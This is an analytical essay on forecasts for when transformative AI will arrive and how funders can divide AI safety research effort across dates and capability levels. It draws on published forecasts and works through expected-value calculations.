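Slow preparations have to begin well before a threshold, so the people planning them need some idea of when AI will reach it. A company that needs three years to secure its systems against state attackers has to start now if it expects automated AI R&D at the end of 2029, but can wait for better methods if it expects it in 2038. A planner who focuses on one threshold system depends on the date even more, because the date affects what that system will be like, who will build it and which governments will have to respond.

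### What the date settles

In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord writes that if transformative AI arrives in 2028, he expects the US president, leading companies and main technologies to be much the same as today. A funder could then name the companies and officials who will matter, and Karnofsky's nearcast would be close to the truth.

If it arrives in 2035, the US president will probably be someone elected in 2032. A burst investment bubble may have ruined today's leading companies, and their successors may use methods not yet invented. US limits on chip sales to China will have given Chinese firms 13 years to build their own industry. China may have invaded Taiwan, the West's biggest source of chips. Unemployment may be above 10%, and voters may support much stricter laws. Ord adds that people who warn about AI may have lost influence by then, because so many years will have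 passed without the changes they talked about.

Moving the date by five years would ruin some plans and barely affect others.

| Plan | If transformative AI arrives in 2028 | If it arrives in 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the current US administration for an AI emergency | The officials who prepared will probably be in office | Most of them will have left years earlier |
| Build a European rival to the leading US companies | Europe has too little time to catch up | Europe could gain a say in how companies build such systems |
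| Require AI companies to report serious incidents | Regulators can use the reports soon after the law takes effect | The reports remain useful whichever companies lead |
| Repair the software that hospitals and power grids depend on | Every finished repair helps | Old repairs still help, though new software needs new ones |

The European example comes from Ord's July interview with Wiblin (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Ord thinks the project would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but might be the most important thing to do if it were ten years away. The emergency plan fails if AI takes longer than expected. A funder could support both as a hedge and accept that one will probably be wasted.

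The other two plans start to help early and don't depend on who leads the field, which makes them safer but not necessarily better. Neither would do much to align a superintelligence, and a funder who considers that the main problem may have to accept more risk of being wrong about the date.

### How far the forecasts move and differ

In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. The group has since moved its forecasts both earlier and later. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) reports that the group's December 2025 model gave central dates of May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, about four years later than before. The editor links the delay to new allowances for shortages of electricity,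 data centres and chips.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI reaches this threshold when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August the project reported that its timelines had become only slightly shorter.

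The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Even Kokotajlo, who expects faster progress than his colleagues, had previously given such a system only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027, thezvi reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. The group also sees a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

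Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times what it was. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the extra speed, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues consider that five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But METR would not be surprised by an overall pace from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. The same calculation then gives about 1.2 to 2.6 for AI alone, which is a wide range to base a forecast on. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, METR also cautioned that AI can't yet contribute very significantly to the central stages of training entirely on its own.

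thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. The technology writer Naam is much more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends suggest. He says the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* predicted.

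Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company has not released comparable details, while METR studied only Anthropic. Both could be right if Anthropic is ahead of other companies, or if AI is improving faster at well-specified tasks than at messy work.

Broader groups of forecasters mostly give later dates. Ord notes in his essay for Forethought that the average forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, fell from about 50 years away to about five over five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates for a more demanding threshold. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of prediction.

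| Forecaster and date | Threshold | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company prefers AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Ord, speaking to Wiblin, July 2026 | AI that could take over the world and has doubled the pace of science | 2038 |
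| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |

A funder can't average these dates, because they describe different events. The institute's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which its median expert considered 80% likely, so the implied chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. However, the institute surveyed its experts before METR's report, and it has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

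Ord thinks his threshold might come well after superhuman ability at research, partly because AI would still need to gain experience. He compares a superintelligence trained in a data centre to an extremely bright new graduate who isn't ready to run a large company. He thinks gaining the experience could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. He also doubts that AI improving itself will set off an intelligence explosion, so the need for experience explains only part of the gap between 2027 and 2038.

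If the funder picks a new target with every forecast, and 40 researchers each lose three months per change, two changes would use up 20 researcher-years, a fifth of the funder's whole budget. But ignoring the forecasts could be worse if the November one is right.

### Planning for a range of dates

Ord recommends planning for what he calls broad timelines. He thinks nobody should be confident in a narrow range of dates, because well-informed people disagree so much. Many of them are themselves very uncertain. In the forecast that Ord used in March, Kokotajlo thought AI would most likely match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in 2028, but his median was 2030. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

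Ord divided that forecast by US presidential term, which gave a 28% chance during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability. Ord's own forecast, for transformative AI, is even broader, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three to 100 years away.

He warns ministers that this uncertainty doesn't justify picking whichever date suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan for no eruption just because experts find that outcome credible too. Governments also can't wait for the uncertainty to disappear, since that will probably happen only when events are under way.

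Long projects can still be worth starting. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, including the time to plan, write and publish it. He sees about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first. If the book would be worth nothing in that case, the risk of being late lowers its expected value by about a fifth.

This is probably too generous, because a book's benefits don't all come at once. Suppose they came evenly between 2031 and 2038. On Ord's forecast, the chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived falls from 80% to 50% over those years. If it falls steadily, the average is 65%, so the book loses a little over a third of its value. Kokotajlo's March forecast for expert-level AI has a median of 2030, so on that forecast a book due in 2031 would lose more than half its value.

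Even so, a project that would otherwise do three times as much good as the best quick alternative is still the better choice after losing half its value. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time. That comparison leaves out leverage, which he accepts may be higher for work done now because few people are doing it.

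### When the important decisions fall

The book calculation treats transformative AI as a deadline. Trevor Levin, on the blog Multiplier in 2026, objects that many important decisions may come afterwards. People have probably made some of the important decisions already, and they will make others shortly before or after AI that could cause human extinction. If humanity survives, people will still have to decide how to use AI's abilities. Levin therefore asks when people will make these decisions, and in which periods one person's work would influence them most.

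He takes the example of someone considering a two-year master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make this person 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that.

If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, the person would do the same amount of effective work before then with or without the degree. They would work for seven years without it, or for five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness with it, which is equivalent to seven years.

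Considering a range of dates changes the result. If AI arrives at the end of 2028, the person loses two years of work to the degree and gains nothing from it. If it arrives after 2036, the person does the equivalent of 11.2 years' work with the degree and ten without it. When Levin weights the possible dates by their probability, getting the degree comes out barely ahead.

Levin then replaces those probabilities with the importance of the decisions in each period. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research endorsed shares of roughly 15% before 2029, 25% for 2029–2032, 20% for 2033–2036 and 40% after 2036. These shares fall later than Greenblatt's forecast for AI itself, which is a 50% chance of full automation of AI R&D by March 2031. Levin finds that the degree now has a larger advantage. In a rough version of the calculation, the person's work before 2037 is worth 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 without the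 degree and 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 with it.

Finally, Levin adjusts for leverage. He argues that fewer people will be working on the problem if the decisions come early, and that the work is easier to target when the companies, methods and leaders are already known. He gives the years before 2029 three times the leverage of 2029–2036, and later years one-third.

| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Product | Share after adjustment |
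|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The products add up to 103.3, so he divides each by that total to make the shares sum to 100%. Getting the degree is now much worse than skipping it. In the rough version, the person's work before 2037 is worth about 87 without the degree and 61 with it.

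Levin admits that his multipliers may be "totally wrong". He adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey. But in the rough version, any multiplier above 1.2 for the years before 2029 makes starting work immediately the better choice, so the decision about the degree doesn't require one as high as three.

The way a whole budget is divided is more sensitive to these numbers. If the multiplier of three were two and the multiplier of one-third were one-half, the final shares would be about 32%, 26%, 21% and 21%. If a planner kept Levin's multipliers but doubled the first period's importance to 30% because of the November forecasts, and reduced the other periods' importance proportionally, the first period's final share would rise from 44% to about 65%.

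Levin's reasoning counts more strongly against research aimed at distant systems than against the degree. A graduate can adapt to whatever happens after 2028, but researchers preparing for a late date have to guess what the technology will look like, and more people will be able to do the work closer to that date. He isn't sure that the AI safety field's current division of effort differs much from the one his adjusted shares imply.

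### Whether short-timeline work keeps its value

A reply under Ord's essay, evidently by Greenblatt, argues that most people should focus on short timelines. Levin attributes the same forecast and arguments to Greenblatt. Greenblatt agrees with many of Ord's points. Besides citing leverage, he expects most work for short timelines to remain useful if AI takes longer, and thinks work for long timelines is less useful if AI comes early.

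If short-timeline work transfers well to a late arrival of AI, a planner can choose it with less confidence that AI will come early. Suppose short-timeline work does ten units of good if AI comes early, while long-timeline work does two. If AI comes late, long-timeline work does ten. If short-timeline work does only two units in the late case, it is the better choice only when an early date is more than 50% likely. If it does six, that threshold falls to about 33%.

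Some plans made for an early date would transfer to a later one much better than others. A good way to find errors in AI-written research would probably help on either date, but a close relationship with the current president's advisers would not help on the later one. Technical findings may not last either. The supposed power law for evaluation awareness failed on other model families within nine months, and ten years could bring larger changes. Greenblatt's claim is plausible for general research tools and trained people, but a funder shouldn't apply it to everything designed for an early date.

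Some short-timeline plans could also do harm if powerful AI arrives later than expected. Another commenter says that companies such as Anthropic justify building frontier systems by arguing that powerful AI may come soon and careful developers should be in the lead. If their work speeds up the whole field, planning for an early date makes that date more likely.

Postponing long projects also has a drawback, because they take years to grow. Ord and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. A funder who postpones such projects every year because AI might arrive soon will never start one.

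Ord suggests that some people prepare for AI arriving early and others for it arriving later. In his interview with Wiblin, he compares this to a town near a volcano, which needs an evacuation plan in case of an eruption within a year and earthworks to divert the lava in case it has longer. He thinks governments pay too little attention to early arrival, while people already working on AI safety may be betting on it too heavily. thezvi, who gives 2027 far more weight than Ord does, also rejects any plan that needs more time than that or that has no fallback if AI takes longer.

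### Plans that change the date

All these calculations treat the date as something to predict, but some plans aim to change it. In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord made a similar point about takeoff speed, comparing a fast takeoff (months or less) with a slow one (years or decades).

They think a slow takeoff is more likely to go well. Safety researchers could study the kind of system that was actually emerging, which might make their work several times more valuable. Public concern could also grow, perhaps leading people to do hundreds of times as much safety work as before. Several developers would probably have time to catch up, so a single system's failure might be less disastrous.

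Extra safety research today matters most if the takeoff is fast, because much more help would arrive during a slow one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that people doing direct technical work may reasonably assume a fast takeoff. Those choosing an overall strategy should not assume this, because their decisions can affect the speed.

Assuming a fast takeoff can lead a planner to approve a policy that raises the total risk of catastrophe. If the risk is 50% in a fast takeoff and 10% in a slow one, and the chance of a fast takeoff is 40%, the total risk is 26%. A policy that cuts the risk in a fast takeoff to 45% but raises the chance of a fast takeoff to 60% increases the total risk to 31%. A planner who assumes a fast takeoff would still approve the policy, because they would count only the drop from 50% to 45%.

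Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of AI modelled on the brain. Such an AI would be harder to understand and control, which would be bad in a fast takeoff. But if it also struggled to understand its own workings, it might improve itself more slowly, making a fast takeoff less likely. They also caution that drawing attention to the power of self-improving AI could encourage people to build it.

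The same reasoning applies to *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt were among its six authors. *Plan A* proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040 through a verified slowdown agreed by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look*. Companies in several countries would scale up their systems slowly and be open about everything except the model weights. Thomas Larsen, another author, says development would take many years, perhaps a decade, "as opposed to just a single year".

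Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, stress that Plan A is a proposal and not a prediction, so it is consistent with his group's forecast for 2027, which assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. A funder has to allow for a possible slowdown. If a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that prevents it, the overall chance is 48%.

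A technical researcher could reasonably work as if the slowdown will fail, since existing safety methods will matter most if it does. A funder who chose a strategy on the same assumption would reject every agreement that takes more than a year to negotiate, including those that could provide more time. But the slowdown has to begin before the systems it is meant to delay are built, so if the November forecast is right, a plan for 2040 needs its first results in 2027.

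If Plan A worked, the case for spreading work across a range of capability levels would be stronger. In its scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, several years before superintelligence arrives. People would have to deal with the effects of weaker AI for much longer, and they would have time for slow projects such as passing new laws and building research fields.

Plan A faces serious political obstacles. Axios mentions a deadlocked Congress and tension with China, and Semafor reports criticism from people who want faster AI progress. Kokotajlo answers that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even if the audience probably won't listen.

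Ord thinks a US–China agreement is more plausible than most people believe, because increasingly capable systems will make the danger easier to see. To check compliance, he suggests chips that report their location, physical inspections, or the destruction of equal amounts of computing power on each side. He recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their nuclear bomber fleets and sawed bombers in half in view of the other side's spy planes.

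A delay could still make the eventual takeoff faster if spare computing power builds up in the meantime. Byrnes answers an argument for hurrying that is based on this risk. Ord, who favours a moratorium on superintelligence, acknowledges the risk and adds that many developers might wait just below the threshold, ready to race when the ban ends. Under Plan A, companies would scale up slowly throughout the delay to try to avoid this, so a funder who supports the plan should care as much about that provision as about the year 2040.

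## Comparing the expected value of focus and spread

A funder has to divide this year's money whether or not anyone delays superintelligence. Levin's calculation about the master's degree multiplied the importance of each period by the leverage of working on it. A funder can do the same for capability levels, but has to estimate how quickly extra work loses value as other people join in. Many of the comparisons depend on that estimate.

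### An early problem and a later one

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared work for two scenarios, one in which AI of roughly human ability arrives within 20 years and one in which it arrives in 20 to 70 years. The value of a little extra work on the problem in either scenario is the probability that people will face that problem, multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it.

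That chance is hard to estimate because nobody knows how much work the problem needs. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* suggests an approximation for cases where people can't guess the order of magnitude. If a problem might need anything from 100 to 10,000 researcher-years, and every doubling in that range is equally likely to contain the amount needed, then going from 100 to 200 raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points. So does going from 1,000 to 2,000, which takes ten times as much work. The chance of success therefore grows with the logarithm of total effort, and the value of one extra researcher-year is inversely proportional to that total.

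This gives the value of extra work on S relative to extra work on L:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here *p* is the probability of facing the problem, *n* is how relevant present work on it is likely to be, and *r* is the total effort that everyone will devote to it before they need the answer. The ratio for *r* is inverted in the formula because extra work is worth less on a problem that receives more effort. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, along with the ratio of past effort, *h*, for another version of the model.

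| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, p(S)/p(L) | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, n(S)/n(L) | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total effort, r(L)/r(S) | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Past effort, h(L)/h(S) | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

The medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. Extra work for an early arrival was therefore worth about three times as much as extra work for a later one, even though respondents thought an early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

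This version assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. The other version assumes that work attracts more work, so a field that is 1% larger today will always be 1% larger than it would have been. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same however large the field eventually becomes, so future effort drops out of the formula. The formula instead uses the percentage that one researcher-year adds to the field, which depends on past effort. The ratio is then 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable.

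Cotton-Barratt designed the two versions to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that neither problem was worth several orders of magnitude more than the other, so an unusually good project on one could easily beat a typical project on the other. But that conclusion relies on the medians. In the first version, multiplying the lowest estimates gives a ratio of about 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives about 153.

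These inputs are now out of date. "Soon" meant before about 2035, which almost everyone then considered unlikely, but several forecasts in the previous section put major thresholds well before that date. If a funder now thought the two scenarios equally likely and changed nothing else, the ratios would be 15 and 3, and both versions would favour early work. But the other inputs have changed too, because the field has grown and AI may do much of the later work. A funder can still use the formula to find out which of these inputs matters.

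### Present work that misses its target

The relevance factor comes from *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), where Ord argues that early work can easily go to waste because people are nearsighted about the future. A researcher might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, that policy would have helped more than research, or that ordinary AI researchers were going to find the answer anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time he was writing was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

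Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. Ord listed correcting a field's course, gaining skills, and attracting people or money. For example, an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to happen in sequence, though he was least certain how much this mattered. He therefore recommended putting more effort into growth and strategy for about a decade, then more into research on specific risks.

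His advice relied on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. The decade he wanted to reserve for growth ended in 2024, so a funder who accepts his reasoning should already be moving towards specific research. When a forum revived the essay in January 2026, one reader thought the field should have invested even more in growth, because it was short of talent and influence.

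Nearsightedness is still a problem, and it is part of the reason Shah and colleagues defer more distant risks. In the funder's example, present work is probably most relevant to today's AI (band A), less relevant to the first automated researchers (band B) and least relevant to systems far beyond human experts (band C). If a researcher-year now were worth half of a well-timed one on B and a tenth of one on C, the relevance ratio between B and C would be 5, much higher than the 1.5 that Oxford researchers guessed for their two scenarios.

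However, research and growth are not entirely separate. A commenter on the original essay argued that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talking about it attracts people who like to talk. Working on a concrete problem can also teach people things they would not learn from planning.

### Dividing the 100 researcher-years

A funder can use the same logarithmic assumption to divide a whole budget. Let the value of work on a band be *w* ln(*r* + *x*), where ln is the natural logarithm, *r* is other people's total effort on the band and *x* is the funder's own. The weight *w* combines the chance that the band proves decisive, what is at stake there and how relevant present work will be. The numbers below are invented.

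| Band | Weight, w | Others' effort, r (researcher-years) | Value of the funder's first researcher-year, w/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: today's AI | 0.2 | 400 | 0.0005 |
| B: first automated researchers | 0.5 | 100 | 0.005 |
| C: far beyond human experts | 0.3 | 50 | 0.006 |

The next researcher-year on a band is worth about *w*/(*r* + *x*). A funder with only ten researcher-years puts them all into C, where the first is worth most. Only after all ten are used does the value of another on C fall to 0.3/60, or 0.005, which equals the value of the first one on B.

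A funder with 100 researcher-years carries on past that point, and does best by keeping the next researcher-year equally valuable on B and C:

0.5/(100 + *b*) = 0.3/(50 + *c*), with *b* + *c* = 100

Others' 150 researcher-years and the funder's 100 make 250. The equation holds when these are split five to three, in proportion to the weights, with 156 going to B and 94 to C. Subtracting others' work leaves the funder about 56 to put into B and 44 into C. Another researcher-year on either is then worth 0.0032, more than six times the value of the first one on A. Band A gets nothing unless the budget exceeds 1,450 researcher-years.

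A small funder should therefore focus on one capability band, while a large one should spread its money across several, even if they agree about everything. The small funder's money hardly changes how crowded a band is, so the best band for its first researcher-year is usually the best for all the others too.

This creates a problem for ten small funders who act at the same time. If each puts its ten researcher-years into C without knowing what the others are doing, C gets all 100 and B gets none, and they achieve about 20% less than they would with the 56–44 split. If they announce their grants one after another, and each takes the earlier ones into account, they reach the best split without a central plan.

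The formula can also score the splits from the start of the example.

| Split between A, B and C | Value added | Share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 56, 44 | 0.412 | 100% |
| 5, 90, 5 (focus on automated researchers) | 0.352 | 85% |
| 5, 5, 90 (focus on systems beyond experts) | 0.336 | 82% |
| 40, 35, 25 (spread) | 0.291 | 71% |

The broad spread does worst because it puts 40 researcher-years into a band that already has 400. That result depends on the invented numbers, and a funder who thought the effects of today's AI were more important, or work on them less crowded, would get a different one. The two focused splits, B and C, have similar expected values, so under logarithmic returns a funder loses less by choosing the wrong one than by putting a large share into a crowded band.

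The best split is still sensitive to the weights. Cotton-Barratt guessed in *Safety tax functions* that the required safety work peaks in the lower part of band C. If the large funder swapped the weights of B and C for this reason, it too would specialise, putting all 100 into C.

### Transfer, handover and crowding

The calculations so far treat work on one band as having no effect on the others. Suppose instead that each researcher-year on B also counts as half a researcher-year on C. The first researcher-year on B is then worth 0.005 + ½ × 0.006, or 0.008, compared with 0.006 for direct work on C. The small funder should therefore move all ten researcher-years to B.

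The break-even transfer rate for the first researcher-year is one sixth, because 0.005 + ⅙ × 0.006 = 0.006. At a slightly higher rate, the small funder would still divide its ten researcher-years between the bands, and above about 0.21 it would put them all into B. At a rate of one half, even the funder with 100 researcher-years should put them all into B, so transfer can favor focus.

Band A would need a higher transfer rate to be the best place for the small funder's first researcher-year. The rate would have to exceed one half, assuming that a researcher-year in A counted equally towards B and C and that B had no transfer of its own. Nobody has measured a general transfer rate of this kind, and the experiments on how models recognise tests suggest that it would differ between model families.

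The formula can also account for the plan to hand safety research over to AI, by treating it as a prediction about others' effort on C. If automated researchers will do the equivalent of 5,000 researcher-years on C, the funder's first researcher-year there is worth only 0.00006, and all 100 should go to B. If nobody can trust the automated researchers' work, *r* stays near 50.

Cotton-Barratt points out that a funder who is unsure which will happen should use the average of 1/*r* rather than the average of the two totals. With an even chance of 50 or 5,050 researcher-years, the average total is 2,550, which would make the first researcher-year on C worth about 0.0001. Averaging the two possible values gives about 0.003, roughly 26 times as much, because the funder's work matters mainly if few others do any. The best split is then about 92 for B and eight for C, which is close to the threshold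 focus in the opening example. So a planner who believes in the handover can still have good reason to fund some work in case it fails.

Errors in counting other people's effort matter just as much. The effort counted in a band has to address the same problem as the band's weight. Someone might include the resilience of hospitals, governments and power grids in the weight for band C but count only researchers who say they work on superintelligence. If another 100 researcher-years of security and policy work would also help in band C, the value of the funder's first researcher-year there falls from 0.006 to 0.002.

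### What success is worth at different dates

A single weight hides the possibility that avoiding a catastrophe leads to a better future in some scenarios than in others. Forethought's note of January 2026 tries to estimate this. It considers full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and separates two ways of doing good:

- Takeover impact is how much someone reduces the risk of an AI takeover, multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover happens.
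- Trajectory impact is how much someone improves that future, for example by preventing an AI-assisted coup, multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens.

A later takeoff could raise or lower the value of the future. It would probably be slower, giving institutions more warning and more help from AI. But China would be more likely to lead, which the authors expect would mean more authoritarian control, and the world would spend more years exposed to wars and engineered pandemics before superintelligence could help prevent them.

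The two authors, Mia and Will, each estimated the chances of avoiding four kinds of failure, given no AI takeover. Each chance is conditional on success in the rows above it, and their product is the value of the future on a scale where 1 is roughly the best achievable.

| Estimate (Mia / Will) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
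| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or major war | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well and can bargain with those who disagree | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Based on Mia's estimates, the future is worth 1.29 times as much if automation comes in 2035 rather than 2027. Based on Will's, it is worth 1.54 times as much. Someone trying to prevent a takeover therefore has higher leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk there by at least 29% more than in the 2035 scenario, using Mia's estimates, or 54% more, using Will's. These thresholds don't account for how likely each scenario is. A funder who considered the 2035 scenario twice as likely would have to reduce the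 risk by about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much in the 2027 scenario to achieve the same expected value.

The paper's advice varies by audience. Under its advice, well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet the standard for concentrating on short timelines. Funders should plan for a date closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively until new groups have formed and new researchers have trained. A slower takeoff might also give funders time to hire large numbers of AI workers whose loyalty they can check. People who want to improve the future in other ways should tentatively plan for about 2045, when they can expect a higher chance of no takeover.

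One foundation can follow these recommendations together. It might pay existing teams to work on B now and save part of its money for projects that need several years to grow. By December 2026 the 2027 scenario is only about a year away, which strengthens the case for giving money meant to help in that scenario to existing teams.

Forethought calls the document a rough research note, and its authors describe several inputs as "illegible guesses". They initially expected later arrival to be better, and say that another model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put short timelines first. The note also contains an arithmetic error. Mia's four estimates for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14, so the advantage she gives 2035 over 2045 should be about 1.75, not 1.93. The correction doesn't change the order.

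Mia and Will give very different values for 2027, 57% and 16%, but their ratios between the dates are similar. The ratio depends only on how each person's estimate changes from one date to another, so people can disagree about how good the future will be and still agree about when to work. Mia and Will shared some of their arguments, though, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. The paper seems right to treat the figures as less important than the principle that planners should count the value of a future without a takeover as well as the reduction in takeover risk.

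### Problems that are solved or not

Logarithmic returns describe uncertainty about a problem, and they can stop applying when people know more about it. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) contrasts giving cash to poor people, where every payment helps, with building a railway, which is useless until it is finished. Planners usually know a railway's cost to within a factor of two or three.

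If making the first automated researchers safe were like that, and needed exactly 180 researcher-years when others would do 100, the funder should put 80 into B and the remaining 20 into C. Returns increase up to the point of success, so partial efforts are wasted. The 56–44 split would leave B 24 short and achieve nothing, and a funder with only ten researcher-years should stay out of B unless others promised the remaining 70.

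Research is more like Fermat's last theorem, which took more than three centuries to prove. If B might need anything from 50 to 5,000 researcher-years, again with every doubling equally likely, then adding 80 to the others' 100 raises the chance of success by about 13 percentage points. Someone certain that B needed 180 would have expected the extra 80 to turn certain failure into certain success. Replying to finm, Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the error can also go the other way. A planner who is sure that B needs 1,000 researcher-years would think it useless to add 80, and would miss the same 13-point increase.

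The curve can also be S-shaped, with small returns at first, then large ones, then small ones again. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses such a curve to relate the chance that AGI goes well to how much research and influence funders have bought by the time it arrives. In its model, a rich funder spends quickly to reach the steep part of the curve, while a poor one saves until it can afford to do so. With an S-shaped curve, unlike in the logarithmic example, a small funder could do better by joining a large effort close to the steep part than by looking for the most neglected band.

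Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their AI safety capital each year, rising to about 35% if AGI was likely around 2030 and safety was hard. They also used the model to test giving up on an early arrival and preparing only for a late one. That worked better only in unusual conditions, such as a low chance of success at first, steep gains from a few decades of preparation, and little risk of losing everything in the meantime. The inputs are guesses from 2022, and Cook and Corlouer urge readers to replace them. But a funder who wants to skip B because it looks hopeless can still check whether these conditions seem to hold.

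The logarithmic formula can also overstate the value of work in a neglected field. If others did only five researcher-years of work on C, the funder's first researcher-year would be worth 0.06, ten times as much as before. Kwa (2022) argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* that doubling the effort solves a broadly similar share of most problems, but makes an exception for those that nobody knows how to attack. For example, few physicists work on teleportation, and the next one to try would probably achieve nothing. Commenters add that a neglected field may have no organisations able to use the money, and that spending $2 million instead of $1 million on a COVID-19 vaccine would not have noticeably improved the chance of distributing one to billions of people.

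This matters most for band C, where the result in the example depends largely on a low *r*. Before relying on that low *r*, a funder should ask for a specific project and a reason to think it could succeed. Where returns are known to be constant or increasing, the funder can use a framework by Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder, which, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, directly estimates how existing work affects the value of additional work.

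### When people have to get through every band

The formula adds up the value of three separate problems, but humanity may have to survive all of them in turn. If the chances of getting safely through A, B and C were 95%, 80% and 70%, the chance of getting through all three would be about 53%. Raising the chance for C by one percentage point would raise the overall chance by 0.76 points, because 0.95 × 0.8 is 0.76. The same improvement to B would add about 0.67 points, and to A, 0.56 points. Improving the weakest stage therefore helps most, if a one-point improvement takes the same effort at every stage.

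The value of improving one stage also depends on the chance of getting through the others. If the chance of getting through C were only 10%, a one-point gain on B would add less than 0.1 points to the total. A planner who thinks nobody can control superintelligence can therefore count success with the first automated researchers as valuable only if those researchers would improve the odds for C or help people stop before reaching it.

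Early safety work has an advantage when its results last. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an AI company that divides growing computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The safety research builds a stock of knowledge that reduces the danger from every later model. As an invented example, suppose five successive models each carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a piece of safety research would lower the risk to 9% for every model after it. Finishing the research before the first model raises the chance of surviving all five by 3.4 percentage points, while finishing it just before the last raises that chance by only 0.7 points.

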